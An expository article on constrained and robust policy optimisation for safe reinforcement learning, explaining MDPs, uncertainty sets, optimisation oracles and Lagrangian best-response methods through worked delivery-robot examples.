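# Optimisation oracles in constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning

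## Constrained and robust decision problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by taking actions in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward does not capture. For example, a delivery robot should not save time by cutting past pedestrians. Constrained policy optimisation sets each requirement as an explicit limit and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within those limits. Many of its algorithms leave this search to an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that is assumed to solve the problem it is given. That problem combines a safety constraint with uncertainty about how the environment works, and both have a standard mathematical form.

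### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Below, "model" always means a transition rule, since that is the part that later becomes uncertain.

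A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A policy of this kind is stationary; a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier. The policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies the algorithm may choose from. The discounted value of a policy under model $P$ is the expected total

$$V_{r,P}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

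so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the weights add up to 100, which gives a rough idea of how many steps matter.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example small enough to work by hand. The agent begins in a start state with two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and the agent returns to the start from either. With discount factor $\gamma$, a policy that reaches the good state with probability $q$ each round has an expected total reward of $q\gamma + q\gamma^3 + q\gamma^5 + \cdots = q\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always reaches the good state has a total of 4.74.

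In larger problems the value is an awkward function of the policy, because it multiplies together the probabilities chosen at successive steps. The occupancy measure removes the awkwardness. It records the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action:

$$d^{\pi}_{P}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The value is then a plain weighted sum, $V_{r,P}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{P}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. In the example, an agent that always picks correctly spends a share 0.474 of its discounted time in the good state, and 0.474 divided by 0.1 gives the same 4.74. The possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy a flow condition for every state $s'$,

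$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

which says that time spent in a state equals the flow into it. These conditions are linear, and one can read a stationary policy back from any solution by normalising $d$ within each state. They also contain $P$, so the set of possible occupancy measures changes when the model does.

### Adding a safety constraint

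A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second score $u(s,a)$, here a measure of safety, and a threshold $b$. The task is to maximise $V_{r,P}(\pi)$ over $\Pi$ subject to $V_{u,P}(\pi) \ge b$. Both values are linear in the occupancy measure. If the model is known, the states and actions are finite, and all stationary policies are allowed, a CMDP is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

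A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint, and strictly feasible if it meets it with strict inequality, $V_{u,P}(\pi) > b$. Slater's condition is that a strictly feasible policy exists. Much of the theory of CMDPs depends on this condition because it justifies replacing the constraint with a weighted term in the objective.

The constraint limits an expected total, so a policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe at some step of a particular run. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) regard this as a defect for obstacle avoidance, where one unsafe step may mean a crash, and they constrain a smooth approximation of the worst step instead. Most of the theory uses the expected total.

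### When the simulator is wrong

Engineers usually train such policies in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. The constraint then holds under the simulator's transition rule, which differs from the real world's. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists sensor noise, contact physics, motor limits and variation among objects as the usual differences for robots. Any of these can invalidate a safety claim based on simulation.

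Optimisation makes model error more likely to cause a constraint violation. A policy gets no extra reward for safety above the threshold $b$, so when safety and reward conflict, the best policy tends to meet the threshold exactly, with no margin for error in the model.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, put a number on the possible damage. They measure safety as a cost $C$ that must stay low, and train across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, a practice known as domain randomisation. Under their assumptions,

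$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \text{average simulated cost} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\times\,\text{average mismatch}.$$

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L$ measures how sharply the real future cost can change between neighbouring states. The factor in front, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, matters most because it is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a small error per step can add up to a large one over a run. This is an upper bound, so it limits how large a violation could be but doesn't predict that one will occur.

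As and colleagues trained controllers for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot entirely in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. With ordinary domain randomisation, the policies met the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both machines. When they added a cost wherever the randomised simulators predicted different next states, the constraint held on both, which suggests that model mismatch, not poor training, caused the violations. Mismatch is not always so harmful. Tan and colleagues report that a quadrotor policy transferred from its training simulator to a second simulator and to a physical quadrotor without further training.

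*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world to show how a policy that is safe in training can become unsafe in testing. Two paths lead to a target, a short one beside hazardous squares and a longer one away from them. In training every move succeeds, so the short path is safe. In testing the floor is slippery, and some moves go astray. An algorithm that optimised for the training model chose the short path, while one that optimised for the worst case chose the longer one.

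### Uncertainty sets and worst-case values

Worst-case planning requires an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of models against which a policy must perform well. This set may be a short list of models, all models within a chosen distance of a nominal model such as the simulator, or a confidence region around observed transition frequencies. A confidence region provides a statistical guarantee. If it contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability every policy does no worse in reality than its worst case over the set. This bound may not hold if the set excludes the true model.

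The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst model in the set,

$$V_r(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_{r,P}(\pi), \qquad V_u(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_{u,P}(\pi).$$

From here on, $V$ without a model in its subscript denotes the worst-case value over models, as if an opponent saw the policy and then chose one model for the whole run.

Memory can help a great deal because the model stays fixed. Suppose that in the start-good-bad example the agent does not know which action leads to the good state. A stationary policy that favours either action does badly under one of the two models, so the best stationary policy chooses between them with equal probability in every round, giving a robust value of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Grand-Clément compares this with a policy that chooses at random once, observes which state it reaches, and picks the correct action from then on, which achieves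 4.29. Much of the research on robust constraints still considers stationary policies, mainly for simplicity.

How hard it is to find the worst model depends on the shape of the set. Rectangularity is the assumption that the worst-case transition can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. In symbols, an s-rectangular set is a product $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$ of one set per state, and an sa-rectangular set is a product $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of one set per state-action pair. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Under the stronger assumption the robust value obeys a recursion,

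$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

and an algorithm can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side until the numbers settle. One global search over models becomes many small ones. Without any structure on the set, computing the robust value of even a single policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, note, which means that an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

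Assuming that the set of models is rectangular can be unrealistic. If a robot's tyres have an unknown grip, that grip is the same on every patch of floor, so the true set of models is not rectangular. A rectangular set that contains it also includes models where the grip is good on one patch and terrible on the next, in whatever arrangement is worst for the policy. Adding these models can lower the robust value but never raise it, and the policy may become more cautious than the real uncertainty warrants. A short list of models is usually not rectangular either, but one can evaluate the policy under each model in turn.

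### The robust constrained problem

Putting the pieces together gives the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP):

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_u(\pi) \ge b.$$

With a single model in the set this is a CMDP, and without the constraint it is a robust MDP. Each $V$ is minimised separately over the set, so the two minima may occur at different models. They are kept separate because a designer who does not know the true model wants a guarantee on reward and a guarantee on safety, and each must hold whichever model is true. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-model problem in which one model is the worst for the objective and the other is the worst for the constraint.

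Sign conventions differ between papers. Here we maximise reward and keep safety at least $b$, as Ma and colleagues do. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues minimise one cost and keep others below a threshold, as do Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. *SPiDR* maximises reward but limits a cost. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also minimise a cost, but in a robust problem without a constraint. Setting $u = -c$ and $b = -d$ converts a cost $c$ with limit $d$ to our convention, and the worst case changes from a maximum to a minimum.

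### A running example

For example, a delivery robot must choose among three policies with a safety threshold of $b = 6$, without knowing whether the streets will be crowded (model $P_1$) or empty (model $P_2$). On empty streets it moves faster, completes more deliveries and keeps a smaller safety margin. Policy A uses the main road and policy B uses the side streets. Policy C stays on a footpath at walking pace, where traffic makes no difference.

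| Policy | Reward under $P_1$ | Reward under $P_2$ | Robust reward $V_r$ | Safety under $P_1$ | Safety under $P_2$ | Robust safety $V_u$ | $V_u \ge 6$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 | No |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Yes |

Suppose the simulator contains only $P_1$. All three policies are then feasible, and A is the best of them, with reward 8 and safety 7. If the streets turn out to be empty, A's safety is 3, which is 3 below the threshold, so A is infeasible in the robust problem. B and C remain feasible, and B is the robust constrained optimum with value 5. B meets the threshold exactly. C exceeds it by 3, so the robust form of Slater's condition also holds.

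Averaging over the models can miss a safety violation in one of them. If training draws $P_1$ with probability 0.75, A's average safety is $0.75 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 3 = 6$, which just passes, and its average reward is the highest of the three. Domain randomisation with these probabilities would therefore select A, which is unsafe under the other model.

A's reward is worst under $P_1$ and its safety is worst under $P_2$, so no single model produces the pair (8, 3) in the robust columns. Evaluating both reward and safety under one "bad" model gives wrong answers. Under $P_1$, the worse model for reward, A appears safe. Under $P_2$, the worse model for safety, B is still the best feasible policy, but its reward appears to be 7 when only 5 is guaranteed.

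The answer also depends on the policy class, which in this example contains only A, B and C. If the class included mixtures, tossing a coin before the run to choose between A and C would be feasible and better than B. The expected reward would be 5.5 under $P_1$ and 6.5 under $P_2$, and the expected safety would be 8 under $P_1$ and 6 under $P_2$.

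## What an optimisation oracle is

The delivery-robot example had only three policies, so one could find the best feasible policy by comparing rows of a table. A neural-network policy may have millions of adjustable parameters, and finding their best setting is itself a hard problem. Theorists often set that problem aside by assuming an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that solves it exactly or approximately. The definition of an oracle specifies its input, its output and how accurate the output must be, but not how long it takes to run. For example, Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, count each call as taking time proportional to the length of its input, however hard the problem is.

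Some oracles only score a policy that the algorithm supplies, while others search the whole policy class for the best one. A theorem that assumes a search oracle may leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Oracles for learning, evaluation and planning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, define the most common oracles in reinforcement learning theory. They consider undiscounted runs of $H$ steps. The action value $Q^{\pi}_{\theta,h}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end, under model $\theta$, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. $Q^{\star}_{\theta,h}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A distribution $\rho$ over inputs specifies where an oracle's output has to be accurate.

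A supervised-learning oracle fits a prediction rule to examples. Its input is a set $W$ of candidate parameters, a source $\rho$ of examples $(x,y)$ and a loss function $\ell$. It returns a parameter $\hat w$ whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\ell(f_{\hat w}(x),y)\big] \le \inf_{w\in W}\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon.$$

For example, a call to the oracle might fit a straight line that predicts a robot's travel time from the distance to its target, with squared error as the loss.

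A policy evaluation oracle takes a model, a policy and a reward function, and returns estimates $\hat Q_h$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\,|Q^{\pi}_{\theta,h}(s,a)-\hat Q_h(s,a)|\le\varepsilon$ at every step $h$. For example, one could call it with the crowded-street model and policy A to estimate how many more deliveries A will complete from each point on its route.

A planning oracle takes a model and a reward function, but no policy, and returns estimates of $Q^{\star}_{\theta,h}$ to the same accuracy. Given the crowded-street model, it estimates how many deliveries the best possible policy would complete after each action. The agent can then choose the action with the highest estimate.

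The constrained planning oracle also has to choose the model. It takes a reward function and a set $\Theta_c=\{\theta: L(\theta)\le c\}$ of models that fit the data well enough, where $L$ is a prediction loss, and returns an estimate of $\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_c}Q^{\star}_{\theta,h}$. For example, the set might contain every street model that predicts last month's logs with loss at most $c$. The oracle then estimates the best value achievable under the most favourable of these models. "Constrained" refers to this limit on models, not to safety. Exploration algorithms use such optimistic values to decide what to try next, whereas a robust method needs the least favourable model.

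### Oracles for robust and constrained problems

A robust evaluation oracle takes a policy, a score and an uncertainty set, and returns a number within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's robust value, which is $V_r(\pi)$ for reward or $V_u(\pi)$ for safety. Many versions also return a subgradient, which shows how small changes to the policy would affect that value. In the delivery example, a call with policy A and the safety score returns 3.

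A best-response oracle takes a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ on the constraint and returns a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$V_r(\hat\pi)+\lambda\big(V_u(\hat\pi)-b\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[V_r(\pi)+\lambda\big(V_u(\pi)-b\big)\Big]-\varepsilon.$$

If there is only one model, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the combined reward $r+\lambda u$, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) points out for costs. Suppose the streets are known to be empty and $\lambda=1.2$. Policy A then scores $10+1.2\times(3-6)=6.4$, B scores 7 and C scores 6.6, so the oracle returns B.

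A no-regret oracle produces a sequence of policies. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define it as follows. In round $t$ the oracle has seen the action-value functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_{t-1}$ and outputs a policy $\pi_t$. For every sequence of such functions and every fixed policy $\pi$ in the class,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_t(s,\pi)-Q_t(s,\pi_t)\big]\to 0 \quad\text{as } T\to\infty,$$

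where $Q_t(s,\pi)$ averages over the actions of $\pi$ and the states $s$ are those that $\pi$ visits. The left-hand side is the average regret, the amount by which the sequence falls short of $\pi$. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a similar definition.

Mirror descent is a simple no-regret oracle. It multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\alpha Q_t(s,a))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In a state with two equally likely actions whose values are 1 and 0, one update with $\alpha=1$ raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second update with the same values raises it to 0.88. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) bounds the average regret over $T$ rounds by a quantity proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes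 four times as many rounds.

### How much each oracle assumes

Huang and colleagues compare oracles using supervised learning as the common unit. The oracle complexity of a task is the number of calls it needs to the supervised-learning oracle, together with the strictest accuracy among those calls. They calculate it for low-rank MDPs, where each transition probability is an inner product $P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle$ of two vectors of length $d$. In the table, $m$ is the number of actions, and $C\ge 1$ measures how well $\rho$ covers the states the agent can reach next. The last column uses $H=10$, $m=4$, $C=2$ and a target error of $\varepsilon=0.1$.

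| Oracle | Supervised-learning calls | Accuracy of each call | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | 1 | $\varepsilon^2/H$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Planning | $H$ | $\varepsilon^2(mC-1)^2/(mC)^{2H}$ | $4\times10^{-19}$ |
| Constrained planning | $2^{\tilde O(d^2)}\,H$ | as for planning | $4\times10^{-19}$ |

Evaluation needs only a single regression. The program starts from random states and actions, simulates the given policy to the end of the run, and uses the total reward as the label. Planning has no policy to simulate, so the known method works backward from the last step, building the labels at each step from the highest fitted value at the next step. Taking the highest value favours actions whose values are overestimated, and in the worst case the error grows by a factor of $mC$ per step. That factor is 8 in the example, which is why the table lists such an extreme accuracy.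 For constrained planning, the known method lays a fine grid over the possible models and plans in each one.

These are upper bounds for known methods. Huang and colleagues leave open whether more efficient reductions exist, so the table does not prove that planning is harder than evaluation.

The remaining oracles only partly fit this order. Robust evaluation includes ordinary evaluation as the case of a single model, and best response includes planning as the case $\lambda=0$, so each assumes at least as much as its plain counterpart. A no-regret oracle is harder to place. Mirror descent takes little computation when the policy can set its action probabilities separately in each state, but this is not true for a general policy class. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies $N$ unrelated options with an oracle that finds the best option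 in hindsight in constant time. It proves that vanishing regret still takes about $\sqrt N$ time, or roughly 1,000 steps for a million options. Learning from a fixed distribution of data with the same kind of oracle takes about $\log N$, or 20 steps. An oracle that finds the best option is therefore not enough to build an efficient no-regret oracle in general.

Rohatgi and Foster ask which oracles are necessary for a task, meaning that any efficient solution to the task could also solve the oracle's problem. They study agents that see rich observations, such as images, of a small number of hidden states. Predicting a number from one observation is necessary for learning in this setting, but it is not sufficient under a standard cryptographic assumption. Predicting from pairs of observations is both necessary and sufficient, given a mild condition on the class. Single observations are enough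 if the agent can return to situations it has already seen, so which oracle is sufficient depends on how the agent can interact with its environment. In a related problem, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) shows that easy planning does not guarantee an efficient learner and leaves open which further oracles would.

### An algorithm that needs only evaluation

The main result of Huang and colleagues is Opt-AC, an algorithm for low-rank MDPs that avoids the planning oracles. It is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates action values and an actor uses them to change the policy. Each iteration first fits a model to the data collected so far and adds a bonus to the reward where data are scarce. The algorithm then works backward from the last step, estimating the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will follow the policy already chosen for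 later steps, and picking the action with the highest estimate. Finally, it runs the new policy, with some random actions, to collect more data. The evaluation oracle is truncated, capping each estimate at the number of steps remaining, because the true total reward cannot exceed that when rewards are at most 1.

With high probability the algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after

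$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5d^3m^2\log|\Theta|}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

runs in the real environment, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate models. This improves the best earlier bound by a factor of $d$. Each iteration makes at most $H-1$ evaluation calls, which cost $H(H-1)/2$ regressions, so ten-step runs need 9 calls and 45 regressions. The earlier algorithms FLAMBE, Rep-UCB and RAFFLE assume a planning oracle, and MOFFLE and SpanRL assume a constrained planning oracle.

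Opt-AC also works backward, but its regression errors add up from step to step instead of multiplying as they do in the planning method, because the later policy is already fixed and the program can simulate it. In effect, Opt-AC plans inside its learned model with far less accurate regressions than the table lists for planning. This doesn't contradict the table, which gives only upper bounds. However, Opt-AC needs a distribution $\rho$ that covers the states an optimal policy would visit in each learned model, and the program must be able to simulate those models from $\rho$.

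The experiments provide little evidence about this guarantee because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, they used a different policy update, taken from the soft actor-critic method. Their variant without the bonus scored 6,152 on a simulated running robot, compared with 4,994 for standard soft actor-critic, but did slightly worse than the standard method on a simulated reaching arm.

### How an oracle error reaches the policy

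Suppose the critic's estimates $\hat Q$ are within $\tau$ of the true values $Q$ for all actions in a state. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest estimate and $a^{\star}$ the action that is really best. Then

$$Q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(\hat a)-\tau\;\ge\;\hat Q(a^{\star})-\tau\;\ge\;Q(a^{\star})-2\tau.$$

Opt-AC loses at most $2\tau$ from the choice. The reward at the last step is known, so Opt-AC makes $H-1$ such choices and loses at most $2(H-1)\tau$ in total.

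An evaluation oracle, however, is accurate only on average over $\rho$. Over the states the optimal policy visits, the error of the worst-estimated action can average up to $mC\tau$, where $C$ now measures how well $\rho$ covers the optimal policy. The bound on the lost reward becomes $2mC(H-1)\tau$. In the ten-step example this is $144\tau$, so an oracle error of 0.001 can reduce total reward by up to 0.144. To bring the final error below 0.1, Huang and colleagues would set $\tau$ to about 0.0003, and each regression must then come within about $10^{-9}$ of the lowest possible expected loss. This is much easier than $10^{-19}$, but still very demanding for a neural network trained on noisy data.

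In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) alternate between a best-response oracle and a no-regret update of $\lambda$, and prove that the final error is at most the oracle's error plus the average regret. If the oracle's error is 0.05 and the average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.01, the bound is 0.06. More rounds can reduce the average regret but not the oracle's error.

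Small errors matter more for safety than for reward when the best policy only just meets the safety threshold, as B does in the delivery example. An oracle that tolerates an error of 0.1 might accept a policy with a robust safety of 5.9. A designer can compensate by raising the threshold to 6.1, but then B fails and only C remains, so the guaranteed reward drops from 5 to 3.

### When evaluation is enough and when it is not

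An evaluation oracle scores one policy per call. If nothing connects the scores of different policies, an algorithm has to call the oracle on every policy, since any policy it skips may be the best. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about $10^{12}$ policies that pick one action in each state. To find the best policy with fewer calls, an algorithm needs some structure that lets it use one policy's score to find better policies.

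Robust MDPs without a safety constraint have such structure when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) counts the oracle calls an algorithm needs in this case. Once the policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and the problem is called a robust Markov chain. The oracle solves this chain exactly, returning the worst model and the values under it. The algorithm, policy iteration, calls the oracle on the current policy, switches every state to the action with the best worst-case outlook under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. A second oracle call per iteration finds the worst-case outlooks of all the actions at once.

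With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

iterations. The proof shows that the gap to the optimal values shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per iteration. After enough iterations the gap is too small for the policy to keep its worst choice of action, and the algorithm never makes that choice again. At $\gamma=0.9$ this rules out one state-action pair at least every 22 iterations. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 pairs, which gives about 8,800 iterations and 17,600 oracle calls. In experiments at $\gamma=0.5$ with up to 256 states, four standard benchmarks took only low double-digit numbers of iterations.

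Asadi and colleagues warn that these counts are not running times, which depend on the shape of the uncertainty set. An $L_p$ set contains all next-state distributions within a given distance of a nominal one, measured by the $p$-norm. For $p=1$ (the sum of the absolute differences) and $p=\infty$ (the largest difference), they give an oracle that runs in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed, so the whole algorithm does too. For whole numbers $p$ above 1, computing the exact value is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of $p$-th roots reaches a given integer. Whether this can be done in polynomial time for square roots has been an open question since 1976. The difficulty applies only to exact values, which standard methods can easily approximate.

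A safety constraint removes the structure that policy iteration relies on. An action that improves the reward in one state may make the policy less safe, and whether the policy still satisfies the constraint depends on what it does in the other states. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues withdrew their claim that about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations suffice to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP, because the proof contained an error. They note that the task is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular uncertainty sets. Robust evaluation is easy for common sets of this kind, so an algorithm that needed only polynomially many evaluations and little other work would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Such an algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist.

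### From "oracle-efficient" to fast

Theorists call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it makes few oracle calls and does little work between them. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, require both quantities to be polynomial. The definition is useful only if it also limits which oracles are allowed, because an oracle that returned the best feasible policy would solve any robust constrained problem in one call. Ko and colleagues therefore exclude oracles for general min-max problems, so they classify two earlier methods for constrained learning as not oracle-efficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* requires an oracle that practitioners can approximate reasonably well and that has an efficient implementation in simple cases, such as small tables and linear functions.

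It is tempting to conclude that an oracle-efficient algorithm will be fast in practice. The argument has three premises:

1. The algorithm makes few calls and does little work between them.
2. Each call has a fast implementation for the policy class in use.
3. That implementation is accurate enough on the inputs that the algorithm generates.

A proof of oracle efficiency establishes only the first premise, that the algorithm makes few oracle calls, and "few" may still be a large number. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm whose number of planning calls grows as $HS^2A\log\log T$ over $T$ rounds, for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the factor $HS^2A$ is 400,000.

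The second premise can fail outright. The algorithm in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations, given an oracle for robust policy evaluation. The evaluation problem is itself NP-hard there, so the iteration count is almost no guide to the running time. Whether the premise holds often depends on the function class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts linear models, where the oracle is a well-understood regression that takes little compute, with neural networks, where it is gradient descent without worst-case guarantees.

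The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Chemingui and colleagues prove their guarantee for an oracle with a known error. Running offline reinforcement learning to convergence in every round would take too much computation, so their practical version takes a few gradient steps from the previous policy instead, and nothing ensures that these steps reach the accuracy the theorem requires.

Defenders of oracles reply that the assumption lets researchers study the statistical question of how much data the agent needs without first solving the computational one. Rohatgi and Foster add that a guarantee covering all the computation is often out of reach when observations are rich, while heuristics based on deep learning could plausibly work well on natural data. Worst-case hardness does not rule this out, because the hard instances may be rare in practice.

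This is a good reason to study oracle-efficient algorithms, especially for supervised learning, where practitioners have long experience of heuristics that work. Success at regression is weak evidence that heuristics can also find the best policy under worst-case models and a safety constraint, which is a different kind of problem. Failures are also harder to notice there. An engineer with a robust evaluation oracle can check that the policy a heuristic returns is safe under every model in the set, but can't tell from this how much reward a better policy would have earned.

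## The best-response oracle in constrained policy search

With only one environment model, a constrained problem reduces to a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, which practitioners have long solved. A best-response oracle solves them one at a time, and an outer loop adjusts the weight on safety between calls. Whether the algorithm knows the model or has only a simulator or a batch of recorded data, the uncertainty set has a single member, so $V_r$ and $V_u$ are ordinary expected totals.

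### From a constraint to a reward

The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a weight $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)+\lambda\big(V_u(\pi)-b\big).$$

A policy gains $\lambda$ for each unit of safety above the threshold and loses $\lambda$ for each unit below it. Both values are expected totals over the same runs, so they combine step by step:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]-\lambda b.$$

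The last term is the same for every policy, so for fixed $\lambda$ the oracle only has to maximise the combined reward $r+\lambda u$, which any standard solver can do. Reward and safety can't be combined this way if they have different worst-case models, because the two totals then come from different runs.

The algorithm still has to find the right weight $\lambda$. For a given policy, the minimum of $L$ over all $\lambda\ge0$ is $V_r(\pi)$ if the policy is feasible and $-\infty$ if it is not, so the constrained problem is $\max_\pi\min_\lambda L(\pi,\lambda)$. The oracle maximises over policies at a fixed weight, so it solves the inner problem of the dual, $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. The dual's value is never below the constrained optimum, and strong duality means the two are equal.

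### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose one known model gives delivery policy A a reward of 8 and a safety of 3, B a reward of 5 and a safety of 6, and C a reward of 3 and a safety of 9. These are the robust values from the earlier table, but now they all come from the same model. With $b=6$,

$$L(A,\lambda)=8-3\lambda,\qquad L(B,\lambda)=5,\qquad L(C,\lambda)=3+3\lambda.$$

The oracle returns A when $\lambda$ is below $5/6$ and C when it is above. At $5/6$, A and C tie at 5.5 and B scores 5. No weight makes the oracle return B, although B is the best feasible policy of the three. The dual value is 5.5, which is 0.5 too high.

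On a plot of reward against safety, the straight line from A to C passes through a reward of 5.5 at safety 6, and B lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum can only find points on the upper edge, so the oracle cannot return B. In the empty-street model, where the oracle did return B at $\lambda=1.2$, the line is at 6.5 and B's reward of 7 is above it. The signed term $\lambda(V_u-b)$ also credits C for safety beyond the threshold, which a penalty on violations alone would not do.

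The gap arises because the class contains only three policies. A mixed policy that chooses A or C with equal probability before the run has an expected reward of 5.5 and an expected safety of 6. Once the class includes all mixtures, 5.5 is the optimal expected reward and strong duality holds. Strong duality also holds for the class of all stationary policies if at least one is strictly feasible, because averaging two occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of another stationary policy. For neural networks that can approximate any policy to within $\epsilon$, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, bound the gap by a quantity of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

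### The repeated game

The dual has the form of a game in which one player picks a policy to raise $L$ and the other picks a weight to lower it. The algorithm plays this game many times:

1. The oracle answers the current weight $\lambda_t$ with a policy $\pi_t$, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.
2. An evaluation routine estimates the safety $V_u(\pi_t)$.
3. A no-regret rule updates the weight. The simplest is gradient descent, $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta\,(V_u(\pi_t)-b)$, cut off at 0 and at a chosen maximum $\lambda_{\max}$. An unsafe policy raises the weight, and a policy with safety to spare lowers it.
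4. The algorithm averages the weights so far into $\bar\lambda$ and the policies so far into a mixed policy $\bar\pi$, which draws one of them at random before a run and follows it to the end.
5. The algorithm stops when the gap $\max_\pi L(\pi,\bar\lambda)-\min_{\lambda}L(\bar\pi,\lambda)$ falls below a tolerance $\omega$. Computing the first term takes one more oracle call.

In the delivery example, with $\lambda_1=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, the weights are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and so on. The oracle returns A three times and then alternates between C and A forever. After 100 rounds, the average consists of 51 copies of A and 49 of C, with reward 5.55 and safety 5.94, and the gap for $\lambda_{\max}=2$ is 0.36. The gap levels off at 0.25 because the weight keeps crossing $5/6$ and averages only 0.75. A smaller step size reduces the gap further.

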